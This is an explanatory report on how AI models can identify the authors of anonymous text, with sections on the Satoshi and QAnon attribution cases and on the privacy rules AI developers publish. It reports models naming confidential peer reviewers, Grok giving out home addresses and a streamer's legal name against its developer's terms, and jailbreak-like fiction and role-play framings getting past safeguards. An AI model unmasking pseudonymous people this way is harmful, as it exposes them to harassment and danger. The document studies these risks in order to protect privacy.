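Nobody outside the companies can inspect that data, so the team gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its success better than users' posting activity did. Between an account that the model identified and one that it missed, its ratings ranked the identified account higher 89% of the time, compared with 78% for activity.

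Tidewren could use the same question to check her own exposure, but a low rating shouldn't reassure her much. Of the 126 Reddit comments that Gemini 4 Argon correctly attributed, 70 came from accounts it had rated below 1.5. As with Stevens, a model may recognize someone's writing without recognizing their name.

Her safety also depends on how much computing the user pays for. The team ran 442 Reddit comments at different levels of reasoning effort, which control how long a model works before answering. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as very familiar, extra effort barely changed accuracy (88% at the lowest setting, 89% at the highest). For accounts it rated as slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%, although that group had only about 19 accounts. For accounts it rated as unfamiliar, accuracy rose from 0% to 8%.

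### Content and style

A text can reveal its author through its content or its style. Some content clues are obvious, such as a reviewer citing their own work. Among 1,559 signed reviews published by journals, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 that contained such a citation and 17% of the rest.

Knowing who works on a subject is often enough to guess who wrote a paper. Opus 5.5 could name at least one author for 53% of a set of 34 papers from the title and abstract, and for 76% from the full text. Knowing the subject helps much less with identifying reviewers. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when it could read the review itself. Style explains only part of that gap, because a review also contains its author's opinions and favourite references.

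Järviniemi found a better hint that style plays a part when he cut sentences from the end of one of his essays. Correct identifications fell from six out of 12 to none when he removed a sentence about his worry that other people would dismiss something as not objective. The sentence contained no fact about his life, so its phrasing probably revealed him as the author, though 12 samples is a small number.

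Models usually combine several clues. In one signed review, the author mentioned being "primarily a wellbeing researcher", discussed a specialist point about economic growth and used British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. Fable 5.2 cited all of these clues and named the right person, but stated only 27% confidence.

Desai and colleagues also checked factual claims in the explanations that four other models gave for their ICML answers. Outside evidence supported 95.9% of the claims they could assess, which makes these explanations much better than the nonsensical ones Piper received. But a model can say something true about a reviewer that had nothing to do with how it picked the name.

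### From a username to a legal name

A Reddit comment normally appears beside its author's username, so a model that identifies the username from the text reveals nothing new. The ability matters when someone posts from a second account or publishes unsigned text elsewhere. Even then, the model has linked the text only to a persona, not to a legal identity. With the ICML reviewers, recognizing the writing was enough to name the person because researchers usually publish under their own names.

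To get from a username to a legal name, a user needs another source, such as a profile that shows both, or an agent that searches the web. Each step can add errors. About 87% of Fable 5.2's more confident answers were right, as were about 90% of the names that Lermen's agent gave for Hacker News users. If those rates held for the same people and the errors were independent, about 78% of the final names would be right (0.87 × 0.90). Both rates come from people who weren't hiding, so accuracy would probably be lower for someone careful.

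Sometimes the user already has the legal name. Suppose Tidewren sends her landlord a long letter of complaint, signed with her legal name. He pastes it into an assistant without the signature and asks who writes like this. If the model can recognize the style of Tidewren's blog, it may answer "Tidewren", and the landlord can then connect the pseudonym to her legal name. The assistant was never given that name, so a rule against revealing legal names would not have prevented this. Scott Alexander feared that his patients would make the same kind of connection, though they would have started with his surname rather than a letter.

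### Rewriting and other defences

Piper suggests that people who want to stay anonymous will have to write in a very different style or have an AI rewrite their prose. To test AI rewriting, Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less identifiable while keeping the meaning. They then had Opus 5.5 and Argon try to name the author.

Rewriting the text worked best on 398 private reviews contributed by six researchers, where it cut accuracy from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. On papers, accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, presumably because the subject matter still pointed to the authors. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and still attributed 27.5 on average after rewriting.

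This kind of rewriting is meant to keep the content, so someone who mentions a degree or a home town would also need to change those details, as AURA does for interviews.

Letting an AI write more of the text may hide the author better. A detector labelled 770 of the public reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the human author of only 1% to 4% of them. But this was not a controlled test, and the people who used an AI to write their reviews may have been less well known.

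Deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. It might keep the posts out of future models if nobody has made copies.

The companies could do more than the writers to prevent identification. The same model, Fable 5.2, gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the API and for 323 through Claude Code, so developers evidently have some control over how often it declines. A whistleblower can't choose which of these her employer will use to try to identify her.

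Authors may eventually be able to deny a correct match, because models can also forge their writing. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum. It had learned a lot about 166 of these accounts and could identify them from real comments. For 74 of those 166, it attributed at least one forgery to the imitated account. An enemy could therefore write something vile in Tidewren's style and offer the model's answer as proof that she wrote it.

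### Who is exposed now

The people most at risk are those who have published a lot under their legal names and also write anonymously, because a model can identify them directly from the text. They include journalists with a private blog, academics who review papers, and professionals who complain about their employers. Mills's advice that only famous people need to worry was reasonable in April but is now out of date, because those at risk include ICML reviewers, most of whom are little known outside machine learning.

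People who have written a great deal, but only under a persona, are less exposed. A model may connect their unsigned texts or second accounts to that persona, but it can't recall a link to a legal name that nobody has written down. This applies to Tidewren as long as neither she nor the people who know her legal name publicly connect it to her persona.

People who have published little are still fairly safe from this method. Crumbhorn's few short bakery reviews give a model almost nothing to recognize. Longer texts are also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

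Piper expects that within a year or two companies will be able to paste an anonymous workplace review into an AI and learn who wrote it. This seems likely for a long review by someone who posts constantly, and less likely for a paragraph by someone who posts less. But the group of people AI can't identify this way is shrinking quickly. Fable 5.2 came out seven weeks after Opus 5.5 and identified who wrote nearly twice as many Reddit comments.

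## Satoshi Nakamoto and the people wrongly named

Desai and colleagues knew who had written each text, so they could check every name a model gave. People trying to identify Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of the digital currency Bitcoin, cannot check their guesses this way. They have proposed more than 100 candidates. Unless Satoshi was a group, at most one candidate is correct, and strangers may believe that the others are secretly worth billions.

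### What would count as proof

Satoshi published a nine-page paper describing Bitcoin on 31 October 2008, worked on the software with early enthusiasts and disappeared on 26 April 2011. Estimates based on Bitcoin's public ledger suggest that Satoshi holds about 1.1 million coins. They were worth roughly $139 billion at the currency's 2025 peak, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), and most have never moved.

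The owner of a bitcoin controls it with a private key, a secret number that can produce digital signatures, which anyone can check against the matching public key. Nobody has signed a new message with a key from one of Bitcoin's first blocks of transactions. Doing so would be the best evidence so far that the signer was Satoshi, although a thief or an heir could do the same.

A signature made with Satoshi's private keys may eventually prove little, even if the real Satoshi makes it. Many of Satoshi's public keys are visible, and a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private keys from them. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that this would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, or about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

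### Dorian Nakamoto, Peter Todd and Craig Wright

Newsweek claimed in a 2014 cover story that Bitcoin's inventor was Dorian Nakamoto, a 64-year-old engineer living outside Los Angeles, who denied it. Fortune (2026) calls this the most notorious of the failed identifications. The reporter relied on his surname, which matched the persona's, and on a remark he made at his front door, which he said she had misunderstood. Reporters then gathered outside his house and followed his car. A five-word denial appeared on Satoshi's old account, the account's first message in years. The denial doesn't settle the matter, because Satoshi had reason to post it whether or not he was Dorian Nakamoto, and a hacker might have posted it for attention. But nobody has produced reliable evidence linking Dorian Nakamoto to Bitcoin's creation.

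In 2024 an HBO documentary named Peter Todd, a Canadian software developer, as Satoshi, which he also denied. The film relied mainly on a 2010 forum thread in which Todd had corrected Satoshi on a technical point. It suggested that the correction was Satoshi finishing his own thought after accidentally logging in under his real name. That would have been a surprising mistake for someone who left almost no other traces. Todd later showed Wired photographs of himself skiing or exploring caves at times when Satoshi was posting. He also went into hiding, because someone believed to own billions in untraceable money is an obvious target.

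The Australian Craig Wright claimed to be Satoshi, but in 2024 the High Court in London found that he was not, and that he had forged documents on a large scale. His case shows that a link between a pseudonym and a legal name can be false even when the person named acknowledges it. People who admit to a pseudonym usually have something to lose by it, which makes them believable, but Wright stood to gain credit for inventing Bitcoin.

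The High Court's ruling refutes Wright's claim, and Todd's photographs come close to refuting HBO's claim about him. The claim about Dorian Nakamoto is better described as unsupported. An assistant that calls all three men "possible Satoshis" overstates the evidence for each of them.

### The New York Times and Adam Back

On 8 April 2026 the New York Times argued that Satoshi is Adam Back, a British cryptographer and businessman, who denies it. The reporter John Carreyrou, who had exposed fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, worked on the story for more than a year. *My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery* (Carreyrou and Freedman, 2026) makes a much more detailed case than Newsweek or HBO did.

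The strongest part concerns Back's ideas. In 1997 he invented Hashcash, which made a computer solve a small puzzle before sending an email, to deter spammers. Bitcoin uses similar puzzles to mint coins, and Satoshi's paper cites Back. Between 1997 and 1999 Back also described most of Bitcoin's other parts on the mailing list of the Cypherpunks, a group who wanted to use cryptography to protect people from government surveillance. He proposed electronic cash that ran on a network of equal computers, with coins that became harder to mint over time. He also suggested combining Hashcash with b-money, another member's proposal, as Satoshi later did.

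These posts show that Back could have designed Bitcoin, but they are weaker evidence that he did, because anyone could read them and build on them.

Back's behaviour while Satoshi was active is harder to explain. He had joined almost every discussion of electronic cash for a decade, yet he made no public comment on Bitcoin until June 2011, six weeks after Satoshi vanished. In 2013 he said on a podcast that he had taken part in the mailing-list discussion of Satoshi's paper, but Carreyrou found no trace of his participation. Back told Carreyrou he had been busy with work.

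The best evidence in Back's favour is a set of emails from August 2008, in which Satoshi asks him to check a citation. Carreyrou suspects that Back wrote them to himself. In the emails Satoshi seems not to know about b-money, although the Hashcash paper he was about to cite discusses it. Back agreed that this was inconsistent. He had suggested in 2020 that Satoshi might have feigned ignorance because so few people knew about b-money. He didn't answer requests for the emails' metadata, which might have shown where they came from. His silence doesn't help him, but if a reporter can treat evidence of innocence as a cover story, it's hard to imagine what document would clear the suspect.

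Carreyrou also gives weight to Back's shifty eyes in the HBO film and his reddening face in an interview. When Carreyrou mentioned in that interview Satoshi's remark about being better with code than with words, Back replied that he had done a lot of talking "for somebody". Carreyrou took this as a slip, but Back said he was responding to a general observation about technical people. This evidence is close to worthless. An innocent man might well go red if he were accused, in front of two business colleagues, of hiding a fortune.

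Back repeated his denial in public. He said investigators keep finding connections because he has worked on cryptography, privacy and electronic cash since about 1992 (Quartz, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier was undecided in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), and noted that the article was "written to be convincing". Roberts, in *What the latest search for Satoshi means for the crypto industry* (2026), attributed the identification to confirmation bias. Unchained reports another objection, that Back's code doesn't resemble Satoshi's.

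The attribution to Back is unproven. Nobody has produced an alibi for Back like Todd's, and Carreyrou concedes in the article that he has no definitive proof. Within a week he told NPR (2026) that "now we know it's Adam Back", but he offered no new evidence there.

### Matching Satoshi's writing

Carreyrou asked the computational linguist Florian Cafiero to compare Satoshi's paper with academic writing by 12 suspects. Cafiero had already tried to identify Satoshi for a book and failed. Back's writing was the closest match, but that of the programmer Hal Finney, who died in 2014, was almost as close. When Cafiero changed how he calculated the distance between texts, other suspects matched more closely than Back. He called both results inconclusive.

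Carreyrou and his colleague Dylan Freedman then designed their own comparisons. They collected the archives of three mailing lists, on which more than 34,000 people had posted before Satoshi appeared. They removed everyone with fewer than ten posts, which left 1,615 people, and then everyone who had never discussed digital money, which left 620. Of these, Back had used the most words without synonyms that Satoshi also used, 521. With the help of an AI model, the reporters also found 325 places where Satoshi's hyphenation broke the New York Times's style rules. Back had made 67 of the same errors, and the person with the next-highest count had made 38.

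The gap between 67 and 38 is striking, but Back was already the main suspect when the reporters chose these tests. Carreyrou had read more than a thousand of his posts and noted the habits he shared with Satoshi. Someone who keeps devising comparisons after the standard ones fail will probably find some that point to his suspect. The number of posts Back wrote may matter too. The 620 people wrote 134,308 posts, or about 217 each, so Back had far more opportunities than the average suspect to repeat an error. That can't be the whole explanation, because some people who wrote much more than Back shared fewer of the words without synonyms.

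Satoshi could have picked up some shared phrases through reading. Before Satoshi, only Finney and Back had used "partial pre-image" on the lists, both when discussing Hashcash. Satoshi used it to explain how Bitcoin's version of Hashcash worked. Anyone who had studied Back's work might have picked up his vocabulary, much as Piper's friends seem to have picked up hers.

Satoshi may also have disguised his style, which is how Carreyrou explains Cafiero's failure. Back had proposed software to help people do this in 1998. But a writer careful enough to alter how often he used "the" and "of" could also have altered his hyphens, or copied somebody else's. In *StegoStylo*, Dilworth (2026) used software to disguise a text by Eric Hughes, another Cypherpunk, and ran a standard authorship test on it. The test ranked Hughes as the least likely author and put a different Cypherpunk first, so a disguise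 can implicate an innocent person as well as hide the writer.

An amateur study shows how much the ranking of candidates can depend on the setup. ULC Legal's *A Blind Stylometric Search Across 12,979 Authors and 104,901 Texts* describes switching from comparing subject matter to comparing common words with Burrows' Delta. The previous top candidate fell to the borderline, and the new leaders were people the earlier search had not included. Huxiu notes that even Wright has ranked highly in one textual analysis.

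Chatbots contributed less to the Back investigation than its publicity suggested. The AI model helped find hyphenation errors in Satoshi's writing, but people chose the test and the suspects and drew the conclusion. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* contrasts this work with Piper's experiment, in which a chatbot named the author directly. Piper's method would be nearly useless for identifying Satoshi, because a model given the Bitcoin paper would recognize it. The model's training data also includes 17 years of speculation about who wrote the paper, so if it now answered "Adam Back", it might be repeating the New York Times.

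### Two studies of "Q"

Cafiero had worked on a more successful attribution, of the thousands of cryptic messages that someone signing as "Q" posted online from October 2017. The messages gave rise to QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Donald Trump was fighting a secret cabal of paedophiles. Many of the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 believed it. In 2022 two teams attributed the messages mainly to Paul Furber, a South African software developer, and Ron Watkins, who ran the message board where most of them appeared. Both men deny it.

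In *QAnon*, the Swiss team of Roten, Studer and colleagues (2021) compared Q's messages with texts by six suspects. They counted how often each writer used each three-character sequence and measured which suspect's average was closest. In *Who could be behind QAnon?*, the French team of Cafiero and Camps (2023) trained software on texts by 13 suspects, then used it to see whose style each overlapping 1,000-word window of Q's messages resembled.

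Both teams found that the style changed when Q moved to Watkins's board, and that the later messages, which make up the great majority, were by far closest to his style. They agreed less about Furber. The French team found him clearly the closest match for the early messages when its samples included a book he had written, but not when it left the book out. It trusts the first result more, because without the book the software was mostly picking up his swearing and racist insults. The Swiss team thought the early messages might be the work of several people, or of someone who wasn't on its list. The New York Times article, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Who is behind QAnon?*, overstated the Swiss result when it opened by reporting that both teams had found Furber "played the lead role".

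Furber didn't dispute that his writing resembled Q's, but said Q had influenced him so deeply that "We all started talking like him." Linguists found this implausible, and the researchers pointed out that their samples included his tweets from Q's first days. Gerald McMenamin, a forensic linguist, doubted that software could separate an author's own habits from the voice he adopted when writing as Q. The mathematician Patrick Juola was persuaded, largely because two independent analyses showed the same pattern.

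If two laboratories arrive at the same name, the result is unlikely to come from a programming error or an odd choice of measure in one of them. Cafiero's two calculations for Satoshi disagreed, which is a good sign that neither had found a real match.

But the teams studying Q were not fully independent. They had been in contact, shared text samples and taken their suspects from earlier journalism. If the real author was on neither list, two accurate methods working from the same samples would probably still agree, because both would find the same nearest match. Their agreement would show that the methods measured style well, but not that the man they named was Q.

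Evidence from outside the texts therefore adds more than a third stylometric study would. Watkins administered the board and could see its account data. In an HBO documentary, he seemed briefly to admit writing as Q, then laughed and denied it again. Furber complained in early 2018 that someone had hijacked Q. This evidence makes the case for Watkins much stronger than the case for Furber or Back. Without an acknowledgement or account records, however, identifying Watkins as Q is still an attribution that he disputes.

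### When the right person is not on the list

The French team's software recognized Watkins's writing in 99% of tests and Furber's in 98%. Those tests used writing by people on the list of suspects, so they don't measure how often the software would name a suspect when the true author was somebody else.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula that takes this into account:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

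Here π is the probability that the target's true match is among the candidates. For targets with a match, T is the rate at which the system picks the right candidate, and F is the rate at which it picks a wrong one. N is the rate at which it names someone when there is no match, so all of those names are wrong.

Suppose a system has T = 0.45, F = 0.005 and N = 0.01. It sounds cautious because it finds fewer than half of the people it could and makes few mistakes. The table shows the results of running it on 100,000 pseudonymous accounts.

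| Chance of a true match (π) | Correct names | Wrong names, match available | Wrong names, no match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22,500 | 250 | 500 | 97% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 50 | 900 | 83% |
| 1% | 450 | 5 | 990 | 31% |
| 0.01% | about 5 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The system works equally well in every row. Precision falls because more of the accounts belong to people it could never have identified, and even a small error rate produces many wrong names in a very large group. Doctors face the same base-rate problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

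An operator can reduce false matches by requiring more confidence before accepting a match. In tests on split Reddit profiles, Lermen and colleagues found that with a stricter threshold, their attack still had at least 9% recall at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that such a system could still find some of the few identifiable people.

That result is uncertain. To reach 90% precision with so few matches, the system would have to wrongly name no more than about one unmatched target in a million. The researchers tested 5,000 unmatched profiles, too few to measure a rate that low. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%. They acknowledge that their estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

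For Satoshi, π is the chance that the suspect list contains the right person, and nobody knows its value. Carreyrou and Freedman's list includes only people who had posted at least ten times to one of three mailing lists and had discussed digital money there. That is a sensible guess about Satoshi, who knew the group's work. But if Satoshi had only read the mailing lists, or had posted under another, untraced pseudonym, the reporters' comparisons would still have ranked someone first.

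The same applies when a user asks an assistant to identify Tidewren from her degree, her home town and her sister's wedding. Those clues may fit a different woman who has put her details online when Tidewren has not. π is probably lower for people who hide their names than it was for the Hacker News users.

### Why a wrong name is hard to withdraw

A person wrongly named can rarely prove the mistake. Satoshi could confirm the link with a signature, but no signature can show that Back doesn't have the keys. Back's denials don't help him much either, because the real Satoshi would presumably deny it too. Todd was lucky to have photographs, since few people could show where they were on a particular afternoon in 2010.

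The case for ruling out a suspect can also depend on uncertain claims. Carreyrou rules out Finney partly because Finney died before an email from Satoshi's account appeared in August 2015. Many people doubted that the email was real, since someone had hacked another of Satoshi's accounts. If it was forged, that argument fails. Finney also has a partial alibi, because a photograph shows him running a ten-mile race in April 2009 while Satoshi was sending emails.

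Being named as Satoshi can put someone in danger even if the claim is wrong. CryptoSlate's *Back to Back* describes fears that the New York Times had made Back a target for kidnappers. A commenter on Schneier's blog argued that any remotely credible accusation creates this risk, because criminals are unlikely to weigh the evidence carefully. A wrongly named person could be in greater danger than Satoshi, because he doesn't have the coins that kidnappers would demand.

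Being named as Satoshi can also affect a person's business. Back was taking a company public when Carreyrou confronted him, and US securities law requires him to disclose facts that matter to its investors, which would probably include a hidden stock of 1.1 million coins. If he is Satoshi, investors have an interest in knowing it, and that justifies the investigation better than general curiosity about an inventor does. If he isn't, he still has to reassure them about coins he doesn't own.

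Corrections reach fewer people than accusations, and they again pair the name with the persona. A search for Dorian Nakamoto still turns up Bitcoin 12 years later. An AI model trained on both the accusation and the correction may learn only that the two names belong together. Most people wrongly linked to a streamer like Tidewren would get no correction, because no newspaper would have named them.

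### The evidence an assistant should require

An assistant needs less evidence to report an accusation than to endorse it. It can tell a user that the New York Times has argued that Back is Satoshi if it adds in the same answer that he denies it and nobody has proved it. The accusation is public, and Back is a prominent businessman who has publicly responded to it. To say that Back is Satoshi, the assistant would need something close to proof, such as a signature from an early key and his acknowledgement.

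Tidewren's case is different because there is no public event to report. If the assistant says "some people online think" she is a particular woman, it has named that woman to a stranger, and the hedge won't protect her. An assistant should therefore not repeat an unproven link to an otherwise private person, even as a rumour.

Before treating any link as established, the assistant should look for evidence of a different kind from the clues that produced the name. If an agent found a woman by searching for Tidewren's degree and home town, checking that she has that degree and comes from that town adds nothing. Her own statement, or a record that only the person behind the account could have created, would be much stronger evidence. The assistant should also ask whether the search could have ended without a name, and whether anyone looked for evidence against the match.

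A model's stated confidence can't replace these checks. It may be well calibrated for authors who publish widely but wrong for someone who doesn't, because π differs between the two groups. Agreement between two chatbots has the same weakness as agreement between the teams that studied Q, since the chatbots may both draw on the same forum post.

Even proof of a link doesn't always justify repeating it, because a correct name would expose the person behind Tidewren. If a user asks who Satoshi is, the assistant can say that nobody has established it and explain what evidence would. It doesn't need to name a hundred people who probably had nothing to do with creating Bitcoin.

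## What AI developers tell their assistants to do

When someone asks an assistant who is behind a pseudonymous persona such as Tidewren, the answer depends partly on rules its developer has written. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs in some detail. Of the two, only Anthropic mentions pseudonyms in its privacy rules, which forbid unmasking someone only when the user means to harm or surveil that person. OpenAI's rules are stricter about private information in general, but they don't specify whether the legal name behind a persona counts.

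### The published rules

Each company publishes one document on how its models should behave and another on what customers may not use them for. A model can apply the first while answering. The company enforces the second mostly by monitoring for misuse and suspending accounts, often after the user has the answer.

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's instructions to its models, tells the assistant to decline when users ask for someone's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online" (OpenAI, 2025). This is a "root" rule, so neither users nor businesses building on the model can switch it off. For public figures, the assistant may give information that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". The examples involve details such as phone numbers and home addresses, and none involves a pseudonym. OpenAI's *Model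 Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but don't name privacy among the changes.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" other people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. The policies don't mention pseudonyms.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties, which would presumably include Tidewren's. It warns Claude against refusing because of "possible but highly unlikely harms" and against helping someone who has "clearly displayed an intention to harm others". This guidance contains no rule about pseudonyms.

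Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "Identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It doesn't rule out journalism that doesn't have those aims. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents.

Either company could also have an unpublished rule about pseudonyms. Anthropic uses some of its narrower guidelines mainly in training and doesn't publish them widely, and OpenAI says the public Model Spec may leave out details.

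*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of service of five developers, including Google and xAI, in November 2025 and found that their restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were. The clause in xAI's terms against violating people's privacy could cover unmasking a streamer, but it applies to users and doesn't specify whether Grok should confirm, guess or search for a name. Gemini's refusals in Futurism's test suggest that Google limits Gemini's sharing of some personal details, but they are weak evidence of how Gemini would respond to a request to name the person behind a persona.

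### Five requests about Tidewren

Suppose Tidewren has become a well-known critic of rent control and has never disclosed her legal name. The table shows how OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules apply to five requests when the user shows no sign of intending harm.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize her arguments | Answer | Answer |
| Say whether she is a named person | Decline, unless the link is generally public and unlikely to cause harm | No fixed rule; Claude weighs her interests against the user's |
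| Guess who wrote a pasted text | Decline if the author has kept the name private | No fixed rule |
| Search for who runs her account | Decline | Usage policy permits it unless it amounts to surveillance |
| Help her check her own exposure | Permitted with her authorization | Permitted with her agreement |

Neither company's rules give an assistant any reason to refuse the summary. Anthropic also asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and Grok's answer about Siri Dahl was far too literal by that standard.

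OpenAI's two conditions for public figures are useful when a user wants to confirm a name. Scott Alexander's surname meets both, because he published it himself and chose to keep blogging under it. Siri Dahl's legal name is arguably public now that a news site has printed it with her agreement, but it fails the harm condition because strangers have used it to harass her. The names from the clinic's database also fail. In an example about a company's employees, OpenAI notes that a good answer leaves out private details "even if they've leaked online".

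Anthropic's rules contain no comparable test. If a polite fan asks whether Tidewren is a certain schoolteacher, the usage policy doesn't forbid an answer, and Claude has to weigh the fan's curiosity against Tidewren's privacy. Claude could reasonably decline, but Anthropic has published nothing that guarantees it will, or that it will respond the same way in another chat.

OpenAI makes an exception to its privacy rule for text that the user pastes in. The assistant may translate, summarize or reformat private information in that text, such as phone numbers in an alumni directory. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so processing it adds little harm. But the assistant may not add or infer anything the text doesn't contain, so the exception doesn't cover guessing who wrote an unsigned letter.

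That reasoning works less well when the user supplies two documents. An employer could paste in a leaked list of performers and his own staff directory, then ask who appears in both. Every name in the answer would come from his files, but the link between an employee and her stage name would be new to him. OpenAI limits the exception to "limited requests", which gives the assistant some basis for declining. OpenAI would do better to state that matching people across documents isn't a mere transformation.

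The two companies differ most on searching for the person behind an account. OpenAI's rule covers such a search because the user wants a private name, and its usage policies also forbid aggregating private information. Whether Anthropic's policy covers it depends largely on what "surveil" means. Someone who follows Tidewren across several sites for months is surveilling her even if he wishes her well, but a single search for her name probably isn't surveillance.

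Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy*, a support page older than the current policy, is stricter in this respect. It forbids using agents to compile profiles of people based on their sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, whatever the user's aim. An agent that gathered Tidewren's degree, home town and family events would seem to break this rule.

### What a stated purpose changes

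Under OpenAI's rules, a user's stated reason for wanting a private name can count against the request but not for it. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for restricted or sensitive content, even for research that seems legitimate. But the assistant should refuse a user who reveals an illicit aim, even if it would have given the same information in another context. When the aim is unclear, the assistant shouldn't ask about it to decide whether to refuse, which seems right because a stalker would lie.

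The assistant may still ask about the purpose of a request after refusing it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants the personal mobile number of Toronto's mayor. The assistant declines and asks why the user wants to call, so that it can suggest an official channel. The same approach would work well for pseudonyms. If a user wants Tidewren's legal name because she never delivered a coaching session he paid for, the assistant can help him get a refund. He would gain nothing by lying, because the assistant will withhold the name whatever reason he gives.

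Under Anthropic's usage policy, whether a user has broken the rule depends on their purpose. This is sensible for a rule about customers, because it leaves reporters and researchers free to work, and the company can examine an account's other activity before suspending it. It helps much less when a model may have only one conversation to go on. A harasser who doesn't reveal his aims looks just like a fan, and the constitution tells Claude not to assume bad intent unnecessarily, so he may already have the name by the time his purpose becomes clear.

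The constitution contains a basis for a stricter approach. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse serious help with biological weapons even when the person asking is probably a vaccine researcher, because the occasional attacker could do so much damage. The same reasoning could apply to requests for a persona's legal name. Most people who ask for Tidewren's name are harmless, but if someone dangerous learns it, she can't undo that. Far less is at stake than in a biological attack, but refusing also does far less harm than turning away a vaccine researcher.

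### Helping someone check their own exposure

Pseudonymous users have good reason to ask what an assistant could find out about them. OpenAI's usage policies restrict the use of people's information "without their authorization", and Anthropic's policy permits analysis that "individuals have agreed to". But when a user writes "I'm Tidewren, how would someone find me?", the assistant can't tell whether the user is Tidewren or a stalker.

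OpenAI has already faced this problem in its rule on political persuasion. In one example, a man describes himself and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant offers general arguments but won't tailor them to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

An assistant could likewise decide how much to help with a self-check by asking what an impostor would gain from it. Reviewing an unpublished draft is fairly safe, because a stalker is unlikely to have one. The assistant can mark the details that narrow down who wrote it and suggest vaguer wording. A list of the clues in Tidewren's existing videos would be very useful to her, but providing it is riskier because an impostor could use it to begin a search. The assistant never needs to state her legal name, because she already knows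 it.

She may most want to know whether any page shows her two names together. She could give the assistant both names and ask it to look, but a stranger who had guessed the link could confirm it with the same request. The NightJack reporter's second search worked in much the same way. A chat assistant has no good way to prevent this, but a streaming platform could offer the fuller check only to someone logged in to Tidewren's account.

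The check also has a drawback for the real Tidewren, because typing both names into a chat creates another record that connects them. She can avoid this by starting with a draft and leaving out her legal name.

### What assistants do in tests

Published rules are weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges this in its March 2026 post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes the Model Spec as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go".

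Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports tests of how well the model followed the usage policy. Testers sent it clearly harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 policy areas. It did not assist with 96.3% of them through the API and 98.5% on Anthropic's website, where the model gets extra safety instructions. It refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.47% on the website.

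The card has no section on privacy or identifying people, and the overall score could hide a weakness there. If all 16 areas counted equally and the model was perfect in 15 of them, it could have assisted with 59% of the harmful requests in the remaining one and still scored 96.3%. It's unlikely to have done that badly on identification, because Anthropic mentions weaknesses in other areas, particularly illegal drugs and eating disorders. But we can't tell from the overall score how well it did. A bare question about who runs an account might not belong in either set of requests, since it violates Anthropic's policy only if the user has a forbidden aim.

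Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests that users presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. Someone who wants a streamer's legal name doesn't need such a pretext, because ordinary curiosity already sounds innocent.

The authorship experiments give more direct evidence about the third request. Claude Fable 5.2 gave an answer for nearly all the Reddit comments through the API, but withheld one much more often through Claude Code. These answers didn't break Anthropic's usage policy, because the researchers weren't trying to harm anyone, but they show that the model wasn't following a firm rule against naming authors.

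OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol correctly named the reviewer for 22% of the confidential conference reviews. On a natural reading of the Model Spec, it should have declined, because peer reviewers' identities are private and the rule has no exception for research. This is the clearest gap between a published rule and a model's behavior. GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower than Claude, but that doesn't show it was more careful, since it may have had less information about the reviewers.

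The gap between policy and behavior was even wider at xAI. Grok readily gave out home addresses in Futurism's test, despite the company's terms, and it gave Dahl's legal name without being asked. Developers can narrow such gaps with more explicit instructions, as the privacy prompt did in the InferLink experiment, but agents that can search the web have followed these instructions less reliably.

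### The case for each approach

A developer could write a firm rule that its assistant never links a persona to a legal name the person has kept private. The assistant wouldn't need to guess the user's motives, and a convincing liar would do no better than an honest user. People who use pseudonyms could also predict what the assistant would do. If the assistant wrongly refuses a user, the user can still go to a platform, a court or a newspaper, but a person whose name has been revealed can't make anyone forget it. The rule needs an exception for links that people have acknowledged themselves, or the assistant would refuse to give the surname that Scott Alexander has published.

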